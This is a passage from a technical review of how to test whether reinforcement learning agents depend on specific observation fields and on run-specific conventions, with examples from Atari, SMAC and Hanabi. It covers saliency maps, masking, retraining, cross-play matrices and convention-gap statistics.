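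Thirty-one students also compared a Breakout agent from each group, and the share who correctly picked the control agent as more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the maps.

In that experiment, the researchers already knew which pixels mattered. Usually researchers don't know this, and interpreting a saliency map then involves guesswork. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about reinforcement learning agents that were based on saliency maps. Only three were accompanied by further experimental evidence.

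Atrey and colleagues ran such experiments themselves. In Amidar, an Atari game in which the player travels along a network of paths and avoids enemies, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. The agent might have been using the score to look up its next move. To find out, the researchers changed the displayed score in four ways:

- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
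- They replaced it with a random number at similar intervals.
- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

All four changes reduced the agent's reward, by different amounts, so the saliency map had highlighted an input that mattered. But the saliency of the score stayed almost the same throughout, and its changes correlated only weakly with the changes in reward (coefficients between 0.04 and 0.27). The map was therefore a poor guide to how much each change would reduce the reward.

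Atrey and colleagues also tested a popular interpretation of saliency maps in Breakout. The maps often highlight the gap that an agent opens in the wall of bricks, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at gaps. Such an agent should still respond to the gap after the bricks move sideways, but when the researchers moved them, the gap's saliency changed markedly. They conclude that saliency maps are good for exploring possible explanations but can't establish them.

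Redundancy between memory and the current observation can also hide an agent's reliance on a field. The agents that Greydanus and colleagues studied have memory, but the blur affects only the latest frame. An agent that remembers where the ball was a moment ago may barely react to a single blur, even if it tracks the ball closely. The researchers' map of a strong Pong agent shows little response to the ball as it approaches, which they took as evidence that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability. The agent could also have been relying on memory.

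### Changing the field in a trained agent

A more direct test changes the field throughout an episode and measures the cost. Let J be the average return over many episodes. If the policy π normally receives the field fₜ and the other inputs xₜ, and the tester replaces the field with f̃ₜ at every step, then

loss of return = J[aₜ ~ π(xₜ, fₜ)] − J[aₜ ~ π(xₜ, f̃ₜ)].

The tester alters only the field's value that reaches the policy and leaves the task unchanged. The other inputs are accurate at each step, although later ones may differ because the agent has acted differently. If the agent has memory, the altered values also enter it. The test needs no training, only enough episodes to measure both averages well.

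The result depends on which value replaces the field's original one. Zero is a common choice, but it may already mean something. For the warehouse robot, a distance of zero means it has arrived. Shuffling values between episodes avoids this problem because the robot has seen every value before. An engineer worried about a drifting range sensor could instead add the expected drift to test the failure most likely to happen.

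Recording how the agent's actions change also helps, because an agent can respond to a field without losing reward. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) uses both kinds of measure to test judges that look for the error in a record of another agent's run. It moves a cue within the record, leaves the error where it was, and checks whether the judge's answer follows the cue. It also measures accuracy, which detects judges that do worse without the cue but don't follow it when it moves.

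In Hanabi, a tester could take an agent trained with the last-action field and have its partner hint "red". The tester would leave the red hint in the hint record but change the last-action field to show a blue one. If the agent responded as it normally does to a blue hint, it would be following the field. Cui and colleagues don't report a test like this.

Noise is another possible replacement. Tessera and colleagues added noise to every input in two of their tasks, with a spread of up to half each input's normal variation. The agents whose recorded actions depended more on the current observation lost more reward. This is weak evidence that recorded dependence predicts the effect of an intervention, because it comes from only two tasks.

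### The problem of impossible inputs

The altered Hanabi observation could never occur in a real game. Changing an exactly redundant field always creates an impossible observation, because the other inputs determine the field's value. If the agent then plays badly, it may have been relying on the field, or it may be reacting unpredictably to an observation that never appeared in training.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) analyses this problem for predictive models. One example is a model whose inputs include a person's gender and whether the person is pregnant. Shuffling the pregnancy input tests the model on pregnant men, about whom the training data contain no information.

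Hooker and Mentch simulated a target that was a weighted sum of ten features, two of them strongly correlated. When they shuffled one feature at a time, neural networks and random forests appeared to rely more on the correlated pair than on three other features with the same true weight, and often more than on a feature whose true weight was 20% larger. Linear models gave the correct ranking, because a linear rule behaves the same way outside the training data as inside it.

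The networks also disagreed with each other more in regions without data. A test on one trained agent could reflect how that network happens to respond to unfamiliar inputs, so a tester should repeat it on agents trained with several different seeds.

One remedy is to draw the replacement from values that are possible given the other inputs. This works to some extent for an approximately redundant field. For example, the tester could change the robot's motor temperature by a degree or two and still have a realistic observation. But an exactly redundant field has only one possible value given the other inputs, so the replacement is always the same as the original.

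The two linear learners show the difficulty. Each entry in the table is the mean squared error after a change to the copy. The average of x is zero, and s is the average of x².

| Change to the copy | Weights (0.1, 0.3) | Weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Replace it with zero | 0.81s | 0 |
| Shuffle it between examples | 1.62s | 0 |
| Redraw it from the values that x allows | 0 | 0 |
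| Delete it and retrain | 0 | 0 |

Only the two changes that create impossible inputs reveal that the first learner relies on the copy, so a tester can't avoid such inputs altogether but can choose them carefully.

One can give the agent values that are individually familiar but conflict with each other, as in the robot tests that paired each task with another task's cue. Suppose the robot's distance field is accurate for one shelf, while the two positions correspond to another. The robot is following the distance field if it stops where that field implies, but not if it stops where the positions imply. If it wanders, the test shows only that the conflict disrupts it.

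In a video game, changing the game's state is better than painting over the screen, because the game then draws the new picture in its usual style. LazyEnemy does this in Pong by keeping the opponent visible but motionless. The situation may still be unusual, but the agent isn't reacting to a black rectangle or a missing paddle.

Another option is to train the agent with random dropout of its inputs, so that a missing or altered input differs less from its training data. *Observation Space Matters* (2020) does this and then shuffles each input in turn. One experiment gave Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, its horizontal position as an extra input that the researchers expected to be harmful. Raising the dropout rate from 1% to 30% lowered the average reward from 2,685 to 688, but low rates made harmful inputs harder to detect, so the researchers settled on 10%. The result describes the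 agent trained with dropout, and an agent trained normally might depend on different inputs.

### Predicting the agent's values with fields hidden

Ellis and colleagues used a different method to test whether teams trained on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), the predecessor of SMACv2, needed to see the battle at all. In SMAC, a team fights the same battle from nearly the same starting positions every time.

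They began with teams trained by QMIX, a method that estimates a joint Q-value, the return the whole team can expect. For each battle and each of three trained teams, they took these steps:

1. Record 8,192 episodes for training and 4,096 for testing.
2. Choose a group of fields, such as the enemies' health, and set them to zero in the recordings.
3. Train a new network, with the same design as the original, to predict the original network's Q-values from the masked recordings.
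4. Divide the typical size of its error (the root-mean-square error) by the average Q-value.
5. Subtract the error of a network trained with nothing hidden.

The last step matters because some Q-values are hard to predict even from the full observation. These are the results for four battles when the researchers hid all the fields, leaving only the timestep:

| Battle | Error with nothing hidden | Error with everything hidden | Difference |
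|---|---|---|---|
| 27 marines against 30 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 6 zealots against 24 zerglings | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 2 colossi against 64 zerglings | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 5 marines against 6 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

The last difference, 0.07, was the highest that Ellis and colleagues found in any SMAC battle they tested. The lowest in SMACv2, which randomises the teams and their starting positions, was 0.12. They conclude that the new battles depend much more on what the agents see.

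Hiding smaller groups of fields showed which ones mattered. Enemy health was the most important single field in SMACv2. In a SMAC battle between two mixed teams of stalkers and zealots, hiding everything about the allies except their last actions raised the error by only 0.008. Hiding the last actions as well raised it by 0.035. The last actions could therefore make up for most of the missing information about the allies.

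The main weakness of masked regression is that the new network can learn to use the remaining fields, even if the original relied on the hidden one. If the original learner has weights (0.1, 0.3) and the tester hides the copy, a new learner can still predict the original's output perfectly from x. Masked regression would then show no loss from hiding a field that supplies 90% of the original prediction.

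A small error in the Q-values can also hide large differences in behaviour. If two actions are worth 10.0 and 10.2, predicting 10.1 for both is only about 1% off but doesn't show which action is better.

Each combination of battle, trained team and mask took about an hour, and all the experiments together took about 1,500 GPU hours. The method therefore takes much more computing time than changing a field in an existing agent, though it doesn't require training a new agent by trial and error.

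### Training an agent on the field alone

A restricted-input baseline is an agent trained on the suspect field alone. It shows how much of the task an agent can solve from that field, as with the Sonic agent that saw only the scoreboard.

Ellis and colleagues trained SMAC teams in which each agent saw only the timestep and its ID number. Such policies are called open-loop because they can't react to the battle and can only learn which actions suit each timestep. The researchers compared these policies with ones that received the full observations as well as the timestep.

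With MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, the open-loop policies did as well as the full policies in several battles. In others, such as 8 marines against 9, they won often, but less often than the full policies. They learned nothing useful in the battle of 2 colossi against 64 zerglings, but open-loop policies trained with QMIX did well there. A failure with one training method therefore doesn't show that a field is insufficient. In four battles, neither method produced a good open-loop policy.

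On SMACv2, the open-loop policy failed in every battle. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (Phan, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) attributes SMAC's weakness to its predictable observations and similar starting positions, and introduces MessySMAC, a variant that adds randomness to both.

The SMAC policies were not strictly open-loop, because they received the mask of available actions as well as the timestep. The mask shows which enemies are within range, and some of the policies' success may have come from it, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the timestep.

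A useful control is an agent that sees nothing. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, trained such agents in a game where four players each choose an action and predict what the others will choose. Normally the players see their two neighbours' previous actions. These are the average scores over ten seeds:

| Agent | Sees neighbours' last actions | Sees nothing |
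|---|---|---|
| With memory | 9.97 | 8.94 |
| Without memory | 9.59 | 9.23 |

The blind agents did nearly as well because they had settled on fixed patterns that their partners could predict. If an agent saw only one neighbour's last action and scored 9.3, we would therefore learn almost nothing about that field. Blind agents also earned a fair amount of reward in some MaBrax tasks, in which several agents control different parts of one robot's body.

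Even a large gap over a blind agent shows only that the field is sufficient for that score. An agent with the full observation may have learned to use something else. When the researchers replaced two of the four players with scripted ones, the agents that could see scored only 4.80 and 4.04, about the same as the blind ones. This suggests that they had relied on their partners' habits too, which the comparison with blind agents alone could not have shown.

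A poor score from a model that sees only part of the input doesn't rule out a shortcut. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows this with a language task in which a model reads two sentences and chooses one of three labels. The researchers hid a code word in each sentence so that the two words together determine the label, but neither does alone. The code therefore doesn't help a model that sees only one sentence, but a model that sees both can use it to score perfectly without understanding either sentence.

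Two observation fields can together reveal the correct action even when neither does alone. Suppose the left door is correct when two indicator lamps match and the right door is correct when they differ. If each lamp is independently on or off with equal probability, an agent that sees one lamp opens the correct door half the time, and an agent that sees both can always open it. A tester should therefore check suspicious fields together as well as separately.

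### Retraining without the field

The most compute-intensive test is to train new agents without the field and compare them with agents trained with it. Each version needs enough seeds to separate the effect of the field from ordinary variation between runs.

One simple test is to retrain the agent with only the observation changed, as *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices* (2025) did for agents that inspect spacecraft. That study trained each version with ten seeds and tested each final policy for 100 episodes. Deleting a field also makes the network's input smaller, which can affect training. To avoid this, Hooker and Mentch suggest keeping the field but shuffling its values before retraining, so that it carries no useful information.

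Masking a field in a trained agent shows how much that agent depends on it, while retraining without the field shows whether an agent can learn the task without it. The two tests can give different results. Tu and colleagues found that the robot policy ACT relied heavily on robot state when trained with it but did no worse when trained without it.

Retraining can make every field in a redundant group look unnecessary. If an agent sees a feature and its copy, deleting one does not reduce performance because the retrained agent uses the other, but deleting both removes all the information. *Interpretable Models via Pairwise permutations algorithm* (2021) uses the term "compensation effect" for cases where correlated inputs appear less important than they are. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing such inputs in pairs as well as one at a time.

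*Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025) tested combinations of observation fields in a physical experiment in which an agent altered the drag in a moving fluid by controlling a rotation rate. Among other versions, the researchers gave the agent a drag measurement alone, with a time index, with information about the rotation, or with both. Each run took 60 minutes. They ran the main versions ten times each but the additional ones only three times, which is few for judging the effect of a single field.

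### Choosing a test

An engineer only needs to simulate a sensor fault to find out whether a finished agent will still work when it happens. Someone redesigning the observation also needs to know what new agents would learn if trained without the field.

| Test | Question it answers | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the field from the other inputs and the history | Is the field redundant? | Whether the agent uses it |
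| Measure how recorded actions depend on the field | Do the actions and the field vary together? | Whether the agent uses the field or the inputs it copies |
| Draw a saliency map | Which inputs might be worth testing? | Why an input matters, or how much reward depends on it |
| Change the field in a trained agent | How much does this agent lose under this particular change? | Whether unfamiliar inputs caused the loss, unless the tester checks for that |
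| Predict the agent's values with the field hidden | Do the remaining inputs contain the information behind those values? | Whether the original agent used those inputs |
| Train an agent on the field alone | Is the field enough to earn a good score? | Whether an agent with the full observation relies on it |
| Retrain without the field | Can new agents learn the task without it? | Whether the existing agent depends on it |

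## How can one test whether a convention is specific to one training run?

The usual test is cross-play, which pairs agents from different training runs. Testing one agent's reliance on a field can't show whether new partners would understand the convention, because a convention involves two agents.

### Building a cross-play matrix

In a cross-play matrix, the entry in row i and column j is the average score when the first player from run i plays with the second player from run j. The diagonal shows self-play and the other entries show cross-play. This is the matrix for four runs of the flag game, where runs 1 and 2 learned "red means left" and runs 3 and 4 learned "red means right":

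| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Run 2** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Run 3** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Run 4** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The self-play score is 1 and the cross-play score is 4/12, or ⅓, so pairing agents from different runs lowers the average score by ⅔. This gap doesn't show which code the agents use or which field carries it.

Reading the individual entries is also useful, because here they form two blocks, one for each convention, which the average does not show. Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores in Yōkai also tend to cluster around several values, so a study with few seeds can miss a whole cluster.

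### Why 45 pairs are not 45 measurements

Ten runs make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, but the pairs overlap because each run appears in nine of them. If nine Hanabi agents score 24 with each other and a tenth scores 0 with all of them, that one run accounts for all nine zeros.

Forkel and colleagues explain that the average over all pairs is still an unbiased estimate of the cross-play score. The usual standard error is wrong, however, because it treats every entry as an independent measurement. They recommend disjoint pairs, in which each run appears only once. Ten runs then give five scores, x₁ to x₅, and

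mean = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅) / 5,

standard error = √[Σ(xₖ − mean)² / (5 × 4)].

In the example, four disjoint pairs score 24 and one scores 0. The mean is 19.2 whether one uses the disjoint pairs or all 90 off-diagonal entries. The standard error is 4.8 with the disjoint pairs, but 1.0 if one treats the 90 entries as independent.

The jackknife, an alternative that uses every pair, recalculates the average with each run left out in turn, and it also gives 4.8 here. Playing more games would not reduce the uncertainty much, because it comes from the small number of runs. Forkel and colleagues' setup can play 5,000 games of Hanabi in about a quarter of a second.

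The full matrix is better than disjoint pairs for detecting a split. If each of ten runs chooses one of two codes at random, five disjoint pairs will all match with probability 1/32. The full matrix will show no mismatch only if all ten runs choose the same code, which has probability 1/512.

Changing only the seed is also a narrow test, since two laboratories would write different code. Wolski and colleagues trained Other-Play agents in Yōkai with 22 versions of the software, which differed in details such as the starting weights, the learning-rate schedule and the number of layers. They discarded 11 versions whose agents played poorly even in self-play. Among the rest, cross-play scores averaged 4.89 within a version and 4.85 between versions. Different seeds were therefore a good substitute for different software in this case, but the study covered only one game and one method, and it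 did not vary the observation fields.

### When every run learns the same code

Cross-play measures disagreement between runs, so it can't detect a private convention that all the runs share. If some quirk of the software led every run of the flag game to learn "red means left", every entry in the matrix would be 1, even though a partner from outside those runs could still read red as "right". Similarly, ten agents could all depend on the last-action field and cooperate perfectly only while that field is present.

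Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found this pattern in programs written by language models. In their ten-round game, which is similar to the pet game, one player sees which of two levers is correct and can show the other player a square or a circle. Revealing the correct lever deducts 5 points, a correct guess adds 10 and a wrong one deducts 10. Five models each wrote six programs, each containing a policy for both players.

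The researchers also tested permuted signals. In this version, the first player presses a button marked "apple" or "banana", and the second player sees a square or a circle. Each button is randomly linked to a shape, and the link stays fixed for all ten rounds, but neither player knows what it is. A code chosen in advance, such as matching the labels in alphabetical order, no longer works, so the players have to establish one during the game.

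| Programs and signals | Both policies from one program | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models, ordinary | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| All five models, permuted | 73.4 | 54.8 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, ordinary | 100 | 100 | −5.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, permuted | 90.5 | 90.5 | 65.4 |

With ordinary signals, Gemini's programs played perfectly with each other but lost points on average with other models' programs. Permuting the signals lowered the average score within a program by 23 points and doubled the average between models. The doubling is less certain because the standard errors for the two cross-model averages are 14.0 and 6.4. Even the higher average is close to the 50 points a pair can earn by revealing the lever every round.

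A similar test would work on Hanabi agents from a single training run. The tester shuffles the colours for one player in a trained pair, as Other-Play does during training, and measures how much the score drops. If training treats the colours alike, another seed could just as easily have produced the relabelled player, so the drop estimates how badly colour codes would fail in cross-play. Like Other-Play, this test would miss codes that treat all colours alike.

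### Partners trained by other methods

Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, tested Hanabi agents with partners from other training methods. They collected 128 agents trained by nine methods and had every pair play 2,500 games, almost 41 million games in all. These are the averages for six of the methods:

| Training method | Self-play | Other runs of the same method | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
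| Independent Q-learning | 23.8 | 11.9 | 11.1 |
| VDN (partners learn a shared sum of values) | 23.8 | 8.1 | 9.2 |
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| Simplified Action Decoder with Other-Play and the prediction task | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 |
| Any-Play with the prediction task | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 |

Off-belief agents are perfectly consistent across runs but lose 19 points with partners trained by other methods. Lucas and Allen suggest that off-belief learning leads every run to the same policy, which other methods are unlikely to produce.

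A low score with an outside partner doesn't show which agent caused it, though. Many agents in the collection have private codes and would score poorly with almost any partner. The collection is also lopsided, since 92 of the 104 agents taken from earlier work build on VDN. The reported standard errors, at most 0.02, reflect the huge number of games, not the number of training runs, and only five of the agents came from off-belief learning.

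Any-Play, Lucas and Allen's own method, gives one player a random number before each game and rewards the pair when the other player infers the number from how the first one plays. This pushes the first player to play in many distinct styles, and the second learns to cooperate with all of them. Any-Play had the highest average score when paired with agents trained by other methods, despite one of the lowest self-play scores.

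The table also contains indirect evidence about fields that record a partner's move. The Simplified Action Decoder adds a field to VDN that shows the partner's greedy action during training. Its agents scored 4.5 when paired with agents from other runs of the same method, compared with 8.1 for VDN. The extra field may have encouraged private codes, but about half of the Simplified Action Decoder agents came from a project that deliberately varied the network design, which could also have lowered their cross-play scores.

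Testers can also write partners that use known codes. In an experiment described by Chirra and colleagues, a coding agent tested its Overcooked policy with partners it had written to use alternative signals. Some could not read the policy's two-marker signal, so the agent revised the policy to switch codes when the partner seemed confused. The revised policy was still incompatible with one counting code. The agent noted in its log that partners written by someone else might differ from its own variants.

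### Human-like partners

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built artificial partners that play Hanabi like people. They trained a network to imitate the moves in 101,096 two-player games from a website whose players share a published system of conventions. Imitation alone handles unfamiliar positions badly, so they trained the network further in self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitated moves:

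loss = (1 − λ) × reinforcement learning loss + λ × distance from the imitator's policy.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two sets of probabilities are, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Entrants to the challenge must register the experiment in advance and then get 1,000 games with the partners. The researchers keep the partners on their own server so that nobody can train against them. The test avoids the blind spot of seed-to-seed cross-play because the partners' conventions come from outside the entrant's software.

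A poor score may mean only that an agent has not learned this community's system. The imitation of human play may also be incomplete. Fukushima and Puphal found that networks trained to copy human games kept the common conventions but lost those specific to human players, such as hinting one card to prompt the play of another.

Dizdarević and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Nekoei and colleagues, which found that agents trained for zero-shot coordination struggle to adapt to new partners. An audit could therefore record both the score in the first game with a new partner and whether scores improve over repeated games with that partner.

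### Comparing plays with the literal hints

Partner swaps show that a convention failed but not which one. *The Convention Gap* introduces a more direct measure, the convention gap, which Fukushima and Puphal also used. It is the failure rate that a literal observer would predict, one that interprets hints without inferring why a partner gave them, minus the actual failure rate.

Suppose hints show that a card is red or blue and ranks between 2 and 5. The next cards needed are the red 2 and the blue 4. After subtracting the visible cards, the observer finds eight unseen copies that fit: the red 2, 3, 4 and 5, the blue 2 and 5, and two blue 4s. Three of the eight are playable, so the probability of failure is p = ⅝. The full calculation also includes hints about the player's other cards, which can change these odds.

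The paper proves that the gap tends to zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what it has seen and heard, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. In simulations that met all three conditions, the gap was −0.01 percentage points over 2.06 million plays.

With off-belief agents, the gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 12.4, 16.9, 19.9 and 21.7 at levels 2 to 5. Level-4 agents score almost as well in cross-play as in self-play, so a large gap doesn't mean that a convention is specific to one run. To test for that, one must compare the gap when agents play with their training partners to the gap when they play with agents from other runs.

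In the two-card game, the literal chance of failure is always 50%. The gap is therefore +50 points for training partners, who never fail, and −50 points for partners with opposite codes, who always fail. If half the runs learn each code, the average gap in cross-play is zero, which could be mistaken for a lack of conventions. The tester should therefore calculate the gap separately for each pair.

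Human games show a similar reversal. When playing cards that no hint had pointed to, people with human partners failed 46 points less often than the literal observer predicted, while people with AI partners failed about 12 points more often. The two groups were different people, so differences in experience may explain some of the contrast.

Fukushima and Puphal extended the method to find where agents use conventions. They sorted plays by what had come before, with these results for off-belief agents and human pairs:

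| Situation | Level 1: share of plays, gap | Level 5: share of plays, gap | Humans: share of plays, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner has just hinted the card's colour | 18.1%, +1.0 | 40.4%, +40.3 | 29.0%, +40.9 |
| Partner has just hinted its rank | 36.9%, +3.7 | 24.3%, +11.9 | 24.5%, +20.1 |
| An earlier hint pointed to it | 40.6%, +1.3 | 33.7%, +6.4 | 41.1%, +16.8 |

For level-5 agents, plays made straight after a colour hint account for about three quarters of the total gap. If the hints carried only their literal meaning, 41.1% of these plays should fail, but only 0.8% do.

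Blocking any common play disrupts a game, so the researchers compared the effect of blocking particular kinds of play with that of blocking equally many plays at random. Blocking the kind that contributed most to the gap lowered the score by 0.39 points, compared with 0.27 for random blocking. Blocking the top eight kinds together lowered it by 1.84 points, more than twice the sum of the reductions from blocking each separately. An audit that removes one signal at a time may therefore underestimate how much agents rely on conventions, because they can shift to other signals.

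### A worked audit of the last-action field

An experiment with four groups could separate the effect of the last-action field from that of Cui and colleagues' bonus for colour hints. Agents would train with or without the field, and with or without the bonus. Ten seeds per group would give 40 runs in total and 45 cross-play pairs within each group.

The procedure would be:

1. Use the same network, exploration settings and total training time for every run. In the groups without the field, set its 55 bits to zero throughout training and testing.
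2. In the groups with the bonus, remove it after training converges and continue training, as Cui and colleagues did.
3. Build a matrix for each group and calculate its gap between self-play and cross-play, with standard errors that allow for shared agents.
4. Calculate the convention gap for each pair, separately for plays that follow colour hints and rank hints.
5. In agents trained with the field, change the colour it shows and check whether they follow it.
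6. Pair agents from different groups, and test all of them with off-belief and human-like partners.

The exploration settings matter because the larger entropy bonus that Forkel and colleagues used would leave almost no gap for masking to close.

The table shows four possible results. The numbers are invented gaps between self-play and cross-play scores, in points, for groups that all score about 24 in self-play.

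| Field and bonus | Bonus only | Field only | Neither | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 12 | 2 | Supports the shortcut explanation, with or without the bonus |
| 12 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Supports it only for agents pushed towards colour hints |
| 12 | 12 | 3 | 3 | Refutes it: the bonus causes the incompatible codes |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | Refutes it: the codes arise without the field or the bonus |

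A smaller gap without the field would support the explanation only if self-play scores stayed high. If masking the field cut the self-play score from 24 to 17, the gap might shrink because the agents failed to learn any convention. Discarding weak runs, as Wolski and colleagues did, would hide this failure unless the auditor also reported how many runs were discarded from each group.

If the field is a shortcut to arbitrary codes, agents trained with it should also follow the altered colour, and their convention gap should be large with training partners and much smaller, or negative, with partners from other runs. If they ignore the altered field, the field may have affected how they learned, but their finished code doesn't depend on it.

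Masking the field might also make runs more consistent by leading them all to the same convention. Suppose that when agents have both the field and the bonus, six of ten runs learn to signal by colour and four by rank, but when agents have only the bonus, all ten learn to signal by colour. This would explain why Cui and colleagues saw more repeatable results, but it would not show that the field had led agents to arbitrary codes. The convention gaps after colour and rank hints would distinguish this case from one in which agents had learned arbitrary codes.

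Ten seeds per group can reveal only large effects. The standard error Forkel and colleagues report for their low-entropy agents implies a standard deviation of about 6.5 points between pairs. Ten seeds make five disjoint pairs, so the 95% interval for the difference between two groups' cross-play scores would extend about 9.5 points either way. With an interval that wide, finding no difference would not refute the shortcut explanation. Ruling out a difference of more than 3 points would require about 76 runs per group, though using every pair and estimating the error with a jackknife could reduce that number.

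Training takes most of the time. Playing all 780 possible pairings of the 40 agents would take less than ten minutes with Forkel and colleagues' software, so there is little reason to leave out the pairings between groups. If agents with and without the field cooperate well within their own groups but not with each other, each group has settled on its own convention, which separate matrices for the two groups would not show.

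If masking closes the gap, a follow-up should mask only the ten bits that name the hinted colour or rank. The full mask also hides the position of a discarded card, which these agents sometimes can't recover. If the smaller mask works equally well, losing the discard information can't be the reason the gap closed.
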